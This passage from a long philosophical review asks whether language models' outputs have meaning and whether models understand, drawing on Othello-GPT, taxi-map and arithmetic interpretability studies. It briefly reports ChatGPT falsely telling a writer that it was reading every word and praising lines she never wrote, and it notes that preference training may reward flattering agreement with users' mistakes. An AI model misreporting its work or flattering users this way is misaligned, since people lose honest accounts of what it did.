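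If this is right, the dictionary argument is wrong to treat a model's training data as bare shapes. The data consists of words with histories, and those histories may fix what the words refer to whether or not the model has access to them. Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has been isolated in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and learns to exchange messages on a screen. When he writes "Get me out of here!", few people would deny that he is using English words to talk about the world.

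Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model counts as a member of a speech community, which they regard as the decisive question. They ask whether the model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. Reference of this kind also takes little understanding, since Luke can refer to Peano while knowing next to nothing about him.

### Whether words need an intention behind them

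The usual objection comes from Saul Kripke, the founder of externalism. He held that a person who picks up a name has to intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since small children use names successfully without thinking about speech communities. They don't rule out that models have something similar. Millière and Buckner describe two proposals that try to do without the intention. Koch proposes that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build the model to carry on past usage, and Pepp proposes that mechanical repetition is enough.

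Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions. They imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people judge that she has said something false, although her sentence has a reading on which it is true. What she had in mind evidently determined which kind of bat she was talking about. They extend the point to all words, because any string of sounds could have meant anything, and a speaker has to intend to use one set of conventions. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. Speakers need not be able to put these intentions into words, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye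 deny that models have even implicit intentions, and conclude that the models' outputs mean nothing.

One of their reasons is that a model gives "bat" the same vector whether it means the animal or the club. This is true only of the vector a token starts with, before attention adjusts it to the surrounding words. A better reason is that a transformer can process protein sequences or brain scans as readily as English, so nothing in its design specifies that its numbers stand for words.

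Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, deny that human speech depends on intentions in this way. A speaker who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may slip and say "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She didn't intend to use the word "rats", but her sentence is still false and would lose her a point in a quiz, so it must mean something. On their account, people produce a word when mostly unconscious processes select an entry from a mental dictionary, and the word's meaning comes from that entry's history in the language. This account is also right about Sita, assuming that her mental dictionary supplied the word for the animal.

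They argue that a language model also acquires its words from people's use and selects among them, whereas waves that happen to leave the shape of a word in the sand select nothing. They cite studies in which models' internal vectors distinguished the senses of an ambiguous word. A chess program makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules, and a chatbot can likewise produce real English sentences with their ordinary meanings.

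Pronouns are harder, because "she" has no fixed referent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they think only the speaker's intention can decide which one "she" refers to. Stone and Stojnić reply that rules of grammar and discourse settle more cases than people suppose. In "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", listeners hear "her" as wrongly applied to Reagan, even though taking it to mean Thatcher would make sense. A speaker who explained that she meant Thatcher would still seem to have chosen the wrong word. The example shows that intentions can't always override the rules, but it is less clear that the rules always determine a reading. If nothing in a model's computation favours Sita or Maya, its sentence about the glasses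 may have no definite meaning.

The dispute affects how people can criticise chatbots. Stone and Stojnić discuss the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who in 2025 asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It told her that it was reading every word and praised lines she had never written. Anyone who calls those statements false is treating them as having meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can call them false only on the meaning that readers give them, which the two philosophers term "ersatz meaning". In their view, readers pretend that a competent speaker produced the text, and the pretence is useful because it often leads them to true beliefs.

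Stone and Stojnić have the better case on whether the output has meaning. Their rule covers slips of the tongue as well as deliberate speech, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's doubts depend partly on a mistaken picture of how models handle ambiguity. But Stone and Stojnić call meaning in this sense "a low bar". They do not claim that chatbots mean what they say, and they give reasons to doubt it. Training on human ratings rewards texts, and might favour replies that begin with "yes", whatever the "yes" agrees to. A system trained like that need not be trying to convey any particular message. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold the opposite view, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić reply that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a chatbot's communicative intentions would consist in.

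### Libraries and newly coined names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give another account of how a model's outputs could have meaning even if the model has no mind. They start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's suggestion that language models, like libraries and printing presses, are a cultural technology that passes on what people have written. If a page blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy that comes out is meaningful even though nobody intended to make it. The copy's meaning is derivative, because it comes from the author's original.

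Unlike photocopiers, language models write new sentences, and Lederman and Mahowald ask how a new sentence can inherit meaning. If a program draws words at random from a library and happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564," each word may inherit its meaning, but Lederman and Mahowald judge the sentence meaningless because only luck put the words together. If a program instead takes that sentence from a book and swaps in another name from its records, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564." This sentence is new and false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure that made the original a sentence. Language models preserve something broader, which Lederman and Mahowald call intelligibility. They produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

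Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility. They imagine a community whose texts have exactly the same patterns as English but very different meanings. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. This is probably true, but an externalist can accept it. In the Twin Earth thought experiment, people with the same inner thoughts refer to different liquids, and nobody concludes that their word "water" is meaningless. Two identical models could likewise produce outputs with different meanings, inherited from different communities.

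Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise a harder problem for the library comparison. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had used it for him before, so it can't have inherited that reference from the training data. In a sharper version, a model has to draw a new picture out of typed characters and name its parts. Nobody can have referred to those parts before, because they did not exist. Lederman and Mahowald assumed for their argument that models can do this, and had not measured how reliably they do.

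Perhaps the reference comes from some other person. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- Raters might supply it during post-training, but a base model could probably coin names as well.
- The developers might supply it, but then two identical models would differ in whether their words meant anything if one team had built its model to chat and the other only to measure how probable sentences are.
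- The user might supply it, but the same prompt could come from a random generator.
- The reader might supply it, which they find the most promising answer, except that a reader can also make sense of marks left by the wind.

The simplest explanation, they suggest, is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. That explanation would also predict how the model answers further questions about her. Some philosophers think that a system has intentions whenever ascribing them explains its behaviour well enough. On their view, this is evidence that the model has this intention, and so means something by its words. The argument is persuasive only to the extent that one accepts their theory of intentions.

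Stone and Stojnić reply with a human case. A friend who is hazy about French history plays the same game and gives the same description of Marion Starlight, but has the politician Paul Barras in mind. Stone and Stojnić think the text is still about Robespierre, because he is the one it fits. Externalists can agree, even though the description in Luke's head did not decide whom he was talking about. Luke's word "Peano" already had a history, but a new name has none and must get its reference from the way it is introduced. The reply shows that a new name can refer without the matching intention. It does not explain how the model kept its description true of a single man throughout, which is the kind of behaviour Lederman and Mahowald introduced the intention to explain.

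### Meaning as a place in a network

Bender and Koller's argument assumes that words get their meaning from things outside language. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject that assumption. "Justice" has no object to point at, and "aphid-sized accordion" is easy to understand although none exist. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends little on what stamps look like. A stamp could be made of clear glass, or be a scent that intelligent ants put on their letters, and people would recognise it as a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, as "stamp" does from its relations to payment, letters and delivery.

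Text is full of evidence about such relations, because the people who wrote it were using the concepts. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning from text with working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which gravity produced. Researchers can examine a model to find out whether it has picked up the right relations, and Piantadosi and Hill cite studies of colour words. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that a text-trained model's internal vectors for colour words were arranged much like the colours themselves, with similar colours close together. Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 a few colour words with the numerical codes computers use for those colours, and it gave good codes for colours it had not been shown.

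This theory supports a stronger conclusion than a causal history does. If having a concept means having the right network of relations, then a model with that network has some grasp of the concept, and its sentences express something it represents. Piantadosi and Hill say that models have intentions in this limited sense. On their view, the octopus has part of the concept of a coconut but lacks other parts, such as what coconuts look like.

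The classic objection is that the theory leads to holism. If a word's meaning is its place in the whole network, then any change in the network changes every meaning. Someone who learns that spiders are not insects would mean something new by "spider", by "insect" and, very slightly, by every other word she knows. Two people with different beliefs would never mean quite the same thing, so they could not strictly disagree. Piantadosi and Hill treat meaning as a matter of degree, which allows a reply. "Water" meant something before chemists discovered H₂O, and its meaning has become richer since. But defenders of the theory then have to say which relations count and how closely two networks have to match. Both questions are in dispute for a model whose network resembles a human one in some places and not in others.

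The same network of relations can also hold among different things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye illustrate this with the logical word "and". "A and B" is true only when both parts are true. An electrical gate that puts out a high voltage only when both its inputs are high has the same pattern, but its output is not a statement. Similarly, turning the whole compass by 90 degrees preserves every relation among north, south, east and west. Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 grids of typed characters, with a few examples of which way each direction word pointed, and it could apply the words to new grids, even rotated ones. It evidently had the relations already but needed the examples to determine which way was north. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this because they count reference as an optional part of a concept's role. History could supply that part, so the two theories work better together than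 separately.

### Functions acquired in post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière combine causes with history in a different way. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but it doesn't represent fire, since a representation has to be able to be wrong. Many philosophers explain how error is possible by appealing to function. Evolution selected some cells in the visual part of the brain for detecting edges, so that is their function. When one of them fires with no edge present, it fails to perform that function and misrepresents what is there.

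A text-trained model meets the causal condition indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium are connected to it no more directly. But in pretraining the model learns only to predict tokens, and it can succeed at that by repeating a common mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on human preferences adds a standard that concerns the world. If raters reward true answers, the model acquires the function of producing true statements, and a false statement counts as a failure. They think a prompt containing worked examples can do the same temporarily, even in a base model, by setting a task with right and wrong answers.

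However, raters reward what they believe or like. Stone and Stojnić cite work showing that raters often prefer a reply that convincingly supports a user's mistake. A model trained on such ratings may have acquired the function of pleasing people. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that schoolchildren learn about the world even though their teachers are sometimes wrong. Post-training on tasks with checkable answers also supports their case, because it doesn't rely on raters' opinions, but it covers only some subjects. Lederman and Mahowald also object that base models seem to produce meaningful text without any post-training.

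Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not arguing that models understand language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that if grounding lets a model's internal states be about the world, and be wrong about it, the dictionary argument no longer shows that understanding is impossible.

### Images, sound and robot bodies

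Many current models also process images and sound, and some control robots. This gives them abilities that models limited to text lack. With a camera, for example, the octopus could learn to pick out a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill report that models trained on pictures as well as text match human judgements about words more closely than models trained on text alone.

Training a model on images and sound as well as text gives it a richer picture of the world, but does less to explain how its words could refer to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Such a network would have a far richer picture of the world than a language model, but it too would have learned only from records of other people's contact with things. They conclude that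 senses and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. The objection that a camera delivers only numbers would also count against human sight, because an eye delivers only nerve impulses. A robot body makes more difference when the robot learns from its own mistakes. If it reaches for a cup and misses, the miss shows that it was wrong about where the cup was, without a rater having to correct it.

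### Whether understanding needs consciousness

Searle would not have accepted any of these theories. The man in the room knows that he understands no Chinese because he would notice if he did, and Searle thinks this awareness settles the matter. He later argued that a mental state can be about something only if it is conscious or could become conscious. If he is right, a system with no conscious experience would understand nothing, no matter how much text it was trained on or how well it could see.

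This has some merit, because hearing a sentence in one's own language feels quite different from hearing one in a language one has never learned. But the feeling is a poor guide to understanding. People often feel that they understand how a zip works until somebody asks them to explain it. They also follow conversations while thinking about the road, and Stone and Stojnić stress that the mental processes by which people find their words are unconscious and automatic. A defender of Searle can reply that all this happens in beings who are conscious in general, and no example from human life can refute that reply.

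Anyone who thinks understanding requires consciousness therefore has to find out whether a model is conscious before saying whether it understands, and no test of its language will settle that. Everyone else can ask what the model can do with a sentence and what happens inside it when it does. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a proposal like this by the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who argues that researchers should study models' representations to settle whether they have the structure that grounding requires, rather than rely on thought experiments alone.

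## What understanding requires, and what the evidence shows

Someone may understand every word of the sentence "The moon's gravity causes the tides" and still not understand the tides. So even if a language model's words have meaning, the model may not understand the subjects it writes about. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have several accounts of what understanding a subject requires, and the same model may meet the requirements of one account but not another.

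### Four accounts of understanding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) starts by contrasting understanding with knowledge. A person can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding involves grasping connections, so someone who understands why a cup of coffee spilled connects the spill with the knee that jogged the table. Philosophers mostly agree on this, but disagree about what grasping a connection means.

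On one account, understanding is an ability. Mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an engine they have never seen, and can predict what will happen to one part if they change another. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that accepting an explanation is not enough for understanding. Suppose a friend tells someone that giving to charity is right because people owe help to the needy. She may believe this but have only a dim idea of how the reason supports the conclusion. If she understood, she could use the reason to work out what to think about a gift to a wealthy opera house. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) uses a similar idea in a general scheme for testing people or machines, in which the examiner chooses the questions and decides which answers and explanations to accept.

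On another account, understanding something means grasping what depends on what. Causal dependence is the usual example. Stephen Grimm compares this grasp to a map whose points can take different values, with arrows showing which values affect which. Someone with such a map of the tides can say that they would be weaker if the moon had half its mass, although nobody has observed this.

On a third account, understanding a subject consists in having an internal model whose parts correspond to parts of the subject. John Greco warns against confusing the model with the thing it represents. A street map of Manhattan helps a visitor understand how the streets are laid out, but what she understands is the streets, not the map.

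In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld holds that understanding is the ability to regenerate a lot of useful information from a small, accurate store. He describes a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof so that he could write it out quickly in an exam, and who would have been lost if he had forgotten even a trivial step. On Wilkenfeld's view, a logician understands the proof because she can rebuild it from a few central points and the rules of the system. He also holds that understanding comes in degrees. When he tells his six-year-old daughter that he was late home because a meeting ran long, she has some understanding of why he was late, but his wife has more, because she can work out what probably happened in the meeting.

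Victorian engineers built machines that predicted tides using wheels whose turning matched the motions of the moon and sun. Such a machine contains a model of sorts, and it compresses many years of tide tables into a few dozen gears. Hardly anyone would say that it understands the tides, presumably because it can only draw a curve of the water's height. A clerk who has memorised next year's table can answer more questions than the machine, but has no model and has compressed nothing. None of the four accounts of understanding seems sufficient in its weakest form.

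Wilkenfeld restricts his account of understanding to people. Without that restriction, it might seem to imply that language models understand, since predicting text well and compressing it well are the same task. He says a computer could store a proof compactly by exploiting runs of similar symbols, but this would not be understanding because no person could rebuild a proof that way. The restriction excludes this case by tying understanding to human memory, so it is not much help in deciding whether machines understand. His requirement that the store be accurate and yield useful information in a given context is a better guide, and it can apply to any system.

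In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) describe human understanding as built from concepts, which are compressed models of what causes what. (Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, is not the Mitchell who co-wrote the stochastic parrot paper.) In their example from astronomy, Ptolemy needed many circles upon circles to predict the planets' motions, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton derived the motions from gravity. They ask whether speaking of understanding in a language model is simply a category error. If it isn't, they ask whether models form concepts of this kind and, if not, whether an enormous system of correlations might serve the same purpose, or even count as a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

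In 2022 they thought language models showed only "limited sparks" of the abilities such concepts give people. Most of the relevant evidence from inside the models is more recent.

### Three grades

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use this newer evidence to replace the yes-or-no question with three grades of understanding, each of which requires a different kind of internal organisation.

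Conceptual understanding requires the model to use a single internal representation for the many ways one thing can appear. Researchers call this representation a feature, and it is usually a direction in the space of possible activations. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active for the bridge's name, phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", mentions in other languages and pictures. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, so it did not simply represent bridges or famous landmarks in general.

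To have what Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding, a model must also connect its features in ways that match how things happen to be. Training may fix these connections, such as the one between Marie Curie and physics, or the model may have to track something that changes as it processes text.

Principled understanding requires a compact procedure that gives the right answer for a whole class of cases. The main example is the small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add on a 113-hour clock. The researchers disabled parts of the network at various points in training and found that the general method had been forming gradually while the network still relied on memorised sums. Training also penalised large weights, which favoured simpler mechanisms and eventually removed the memorised answers.

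This network understands almost perfectly if understanding is compression, but very little if understanding is the ability to explain and to deal with related questions. It cannot explain anything, and it could not add on a clock with 12 hours. Beckmann and Queloz reply in effect that the network's grasp is real but narrow. They call it "crystallised", because training fixed it, and contrast it with "fluid" understanding, which finds a new principle on the spot. Critics such as François Chollet argued in 2024 that language models mostly reuse stored program templates. Beckmann and Queloz answer that a stored procedure can still embody a grasp of how something works, which seems right. Stored procedures alone also poorly explain how models have solved open mathematical problems since 2024.

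### Presence, use and error

To find out whether a model represents something, researchers usually begin with a probe, a simple classifier. They run the model on many inputs, record its activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict from these activations alone whether an input has a certain property. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, that layer's activations contain information about the property.

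A model may not use the information that a probe finds in it. A mechanic can tell from a warm engine that someone has driven the car recently, although the engine does nothing with that information. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from raw traces of the input, so experimenters train the same probe on a network with random weights for comparison.

An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. The experimenter changes the activations and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations. The model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Templeton and colleagues instead amplified the bridge feature, holding it at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude then replied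 that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than that it had none.

A state that carries information and affects the output is a representation only if it can also be wrong. To explain how a feature can be wrong, Beckmann and Queloz use Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, in which a state gets its function from what training selected it to do. Gradient descent kept the bridge feature because it improved predictions when the bridge was the topic. When experimenters force the feature on during a conversation about something else, it misrepresents the topic.

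The worry that pretraining also rewards repeating common human errors applies here too, but less so when the training data contain no errors. Every move in a corpus of legal games is consistent with the true position on the board, so representing the board wrongly cannot improve the predictions of a network trained on them. This is one reason so much of the argument has been about a board game.

### Othello-GPT

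In Othello, one player has black discs and the other has white, and they take turns placing them on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. All the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds a square.

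Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on such lists. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). The researchers did not give it the rules, show it the board or tell it that a board existed. One version learned from four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, and the researchers kept the rest for testing. The best-known results come from another version, which learned from 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random.

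After training, the move the model rated most probable was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only multiply each activation by a number and add the results, were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than their error rate of about 27 per cent on a network with random weights. A slightly more complex probe reduced the error to 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on the random network.

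The result left room for doubt. If reading the board takes a complicated probe, the network may represent the board only implicitly, as a climate model can represent a jet stream without having a variable for one. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by probing the same network for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, where "mine" means belonging to whoever moves next. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy. In hindsight this is the natural way for the network to store the position, because the rule for a legal move is the same whichever player is moving.

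The most important part of the study is the intervention, which changes the network's representation of the board but not the list of moves it has received. Suppose it is Black's turn, and the fourth row has a black disc on C4, white discs on D4 and E4, and nothing on F4. Black can play F4 because this traps the two white discs. If E4 were black, a disc on F4 would trap nothing in that row. So if the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves, changing E4 from white to black in that representation should make it stop predicting F4, unless F4 is legal along some other line.

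Li and colleagues did this for 1,000 positions, altering one square each time. They took as many of the network's top predictions as the altered position had legal moves, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if it had kept predicting moves for the original position. On another 1,000 altered positions that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The network can't have seen those positions in training, so it was not recalling what usually followed them. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, and could also make the network treat an occupied square as empty.

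Li has compared the network to a crow that overhears two people calling out their moves in a board game and starts to call out legal moves itself. The players find seeds near its perch laid out like the board, and when they rearrange the seeds, the crow's calls change to match the new arrangement. Most people would conclude that the crow was keeping track of the game.

The comparison is fair, though it makes the network seem simpler than it is. Nanda and colleagues expected the network to finish working out the board before the legal moves. But from about the thirtieth move, it often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a method that needs less computation may be enough. Yet altering the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors on average.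 The network apparently has more than one way of finding legal moves and uses them together.

### Bags of heuristics

A person would work out the board by starting from the opening position and updating it one move at a time. The network, a transformer, can't do this over a whole game. Each update would need the result of the one before, and a game lasts up to 60 moves, but the network has only eight layers to carry out successive steps.

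Beckmann and Queloz describe research by Lin and colleagues (2024), who found many small local rules in the network. One unit responds when a player has just taken A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to that player. This is often right, because a disc on A4 may well trap its neighbours along the row. If those neighbours already formed part of a different pattern, it is wrong, and other units have to correct it. The rule applies only to that part of the board. Other units respond to how far the game has gone and raise the probability of edge moves, which are more often legal late in the game. Researchers call such a collection of rules of thumb a bag of heuristics.

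The bag of heuristics explains how the network arrives at its representation of the board. It doesn't prove that the network has no world model, as sceptics sometimes claim, because the interventions showed that the representation exists and affects the moves. It does count against the stronger claim that the network contains a single rule for how discs change colour and applies it everywhere. No one has found such a rule in the network. On Beckmann and Queloz's scale, the network keeps track of a changing state of the world without principled understanding of the game. It also does badly by Wilkenfeld's standard, since a short computer program could hold the rules of Othello in far less space.

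Some of the untidiness may come from the architecture. A program can apply one rule to every square in a loop, but a transformer processing a single move has to do its checks in parallel, and may need a separate copy of the rule for each part of the board. Those copies would look a lot like a large set of separate heuristics. The rule for A4, however, is not an accurate copy of the game's rule, because it ignores who holds B4 and C4.

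### Maps of Manhattan

The best-known evidence against world models comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024). Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a start, an end and then every turn, such as "north" or "northwest". They then reconstructed the street map implied by the routes the models generated. They kept all the real intersections and added a nonexistent street only when they could not explain a route without one.

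The maps were tangled, with streets running in physically impossible directions. To test whether a few errors in otherwise good routes could have caused this, Vafa and colleagues added errors to correct routes and reconstructed maps from those. They concluded from the comparison that occasional errors did not explain the result, and that the model was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

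The result circulated as a warning that a system can give good directions without knowing the city. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) argues that routes alone are not enough to judge the model's map. A driver with an excellent map will still take impossible turns if she loses track of where she is on it, and her routes cannot show whether she misjudged her position or the map was wrong. The paper intervenes on the taxi model's internals, as Li and colleagues did with an Othello model, and finds that the model contains a faithful map and uses it to navigate. The failures arise in the processes that use the map.

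This changes what the taxi experiment is evidence for, although the model's routes are still just as bad. On the internal-model account, the model understands the layout of Manhattan rather well, but on the ability account it understands the layout only in part, because understanding should include being able to find one's way. *World Modeling in Transformers* recommends studying the whole process of "world modeling", not just whether a map exists. This is good advice for interpreting Othello-GPT too, where researchers have focused more on finding a representation of the board than on how well the network uses it.

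### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Othello-GPT and the taxi model each perform a single task. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic developed a way to trace which features influence which others when a large model answers a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues applied it to a Claude 3.5 model adding 36 and 59, and Beckmann and Queloz report the results.

The model combined a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit, instead of adding the columns and carrying. One pathway put the answer at about 92. Others computed the last digit, including one that used only the final digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9, to get 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is the right answer. The method works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

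Is this understanding or a collection of tricks? The pathway for the last digit is exact for any pair of numbers and is part of what children learn at school. The estimate of size is a rule of thumb. Neither gives the answer alone, but together they are reliable over a certain range. People who add in their heads do something similar when they check an exact result against a rough one. Unlike the model, a person can usually also add on paper by a method that works for numbers of any length, and knows to switch to it when the numbers get long.

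Fact retrieval is similarly mixed. When a model was given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" raised the probability of all sports, including football, while the name separately raised the probability of basketball and lowered that of the others. A model with only the first pathway would be guessing from the kind of sentence, because the fact about Jordan comes through the second.

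Merullo and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of division across whole models. They separated weights that matter for many kinds of text from weights that matter only for a few. When they removed the second group, the model largely lost its ability to recite passages and to answer factual questions from memory. It mostly kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text in its prompt. Reciting and reasoning therefore seem to rely on partly different weights. This matters for testing because a test meant to measure one ability may be measuring the other.

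### Changing a familiar task

Even without access to a model's activations, researchers can alter a task so that a shortcut and a sound method give different answers. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a model reads an argument, such as one for letting people with a criminal conviction vote, and picks which of two statements fits it. BERT scored almost as well as people, but words such as "not" in the statements gave away many of the answers. When researchers rebalanced the test to remove this clue, BERT's score fell to the level of guessing.

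Ullman (2023) took a similar approach to tests of reasoning about beliefs. In the standard story, a woman finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the right answer is that she thinks it contains chocolate. In Ullman's version the bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-3.5, which passed the original test, often still answered "chocolate". Anything that had worked out what the woman could see would be unlikely to give that answer.

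In a reply, Pi and colleagues (2025) examined the errors and found that many disappeared when the story spelled out that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. On their reading, the model could reason about beliefs but had not connected "transparent" with being able to see inside. One altered test therefore rarely settles whether a model understands beliefs, because a story about beliefs also draws on ordinary knowledge about objects.

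BERT dates from 2018 and GPT-3.5 from 2022, so a model from 2026 may not share these failures. A pass would also mean less now than it would have then, because people have published and discussed the transparent bag task for more than three years, and a new model's training data may include many examples of it. Other altered tasks also stop being informative once they become familiar.

Melanie Mitchell still thought in August 2026 that researchers lacked adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she regards AI as a kind of "alien intelligence" and recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. He tapped out the right answers with his hoof until an investigator made sure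 the questioner did not know them. Hans had been using the questioner's small movements as cues to stop.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

A related worry, named "Potemkin understanding" in 2025, is that a model can define a concept correctly and then misapply it. The name refers to the sham villages that Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great. For example, a model might explain that in an ABAB verse the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but when asked to write one, end the first line with "stone" and the third with "river". A person who gave that explanation would hardly ever make that mistake.

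Examiners ask for a definition and a few applications and take the rest for granted, because people who can define a rhyme scheme can nearly always recognise one. Mitchell and Krakauer argued in 2022 that tests which are good proxies for wider abilities in people may not be good proxies in machines. If a model can produce definitions and verses by different mechanisms, a perfect definition is little evidence that it can write the verse. Merullo and colleagues found a separation between recitation and reasoning, which makes different mechanisms a realistic possibility, although their experiment was not about definitions.

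On Hills's account, a model like this can make a correct statement but can't do anything with it, like the person with the borrowed opinion about charity. That seems right when the model fails regularly. A single bad verse is much weaker evidence, and the tokenizer may be partly responsible, because a model that receives "river" as a number has to learn separately how the word sounds. The pattern also isn't necessarily a permanent feature of language models, because it describes how particular models do on particular concepts. Researchers have to test it again for each new generation.

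People also sometimes fail to apply what they can state. The argument "All apples are vegetation, all vegetation is an institution, therefore some apples are institutions" is valid, because the conclusion must be true if the premises are true and apples exist. Language models are less likely to accept it than an argument of the same form about apples and fruit. Beckmann and Queloz cite two studies from 2025 that found the reason inside the models. Some parts tracked the logical form correctly, but other parts, which responded to how plausible the sentences were, overrode them.

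People make the same mistake, which psychologists have long known about and call a content effect. They tend to reject valid arguments with absurd conclusions and accept invalid ones whose conclusions they believe. A content effect alone therefore isn't enough to show that a model doesn't understand logic, because the same reasoning would show that most people don't understand it either.

Beckmann and Queloz think people, unlike language models, can notice when a rule of thumb is misleading them and override it. Someone who has accepted a bad argument, for example, can often see the mistake when reminded to ignore whether the conclusion is true. But it is less clear than Beckmann and Queloz suggest that models lack this ability. A reasoning model that writes out its steps may catch an error that a quick answer would contain, much as a person does with pencil and paper. Studies of a single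 pass through the network can't show how often this succeeds.

### Ascribing understanding to a mixture

Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Some store text word for word, some rely on accidental correlations, and some track real structure. They run side by side with little central control, so an answer combines the outputs of many mechanisms that differ greatly in reliability and seldom exchange information.

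If this is right, there is no general answer to whether a language model understands. A model may understand addition for numbers up to a certain size, but only repeat something it has read about the causes of the First World War. It may even answer one question about the tides from a sound grasp of how they work and the next from a remembered phrase. People do both too, but with people it is usually easier to tell which.

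Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a model doesn't deserve the trust that a mind with a few unifying principles would, because success across many tests could come from understanding or from many shortcuts, and the two look alike from outside. This is a strong argument about trust but a weaker one about whether the understanding exists, because a sound mechanism is still sound when the model also uses shortcuts.

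It matters more which mechanism determines the answer when the two give different results. An experienced nurse may estimate most doses by rule of thumb and still understand the pharmacology, provided she calculates the dose when a patient is unusually small or has failing kidneys. If she used the rule in those cases too, her colleagues would say that she had learned some pharmacology but did not understand dosing. For Othello-GPT, the evidence is fairly good. When experimenters changed the board into positions no game could reach, where habits from training should have helped least, its moves followed the changed board. In the experiments on logical arguments, a sound mechanism was present, but the other mechanism overrode it.

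## What it would take for a model to know something

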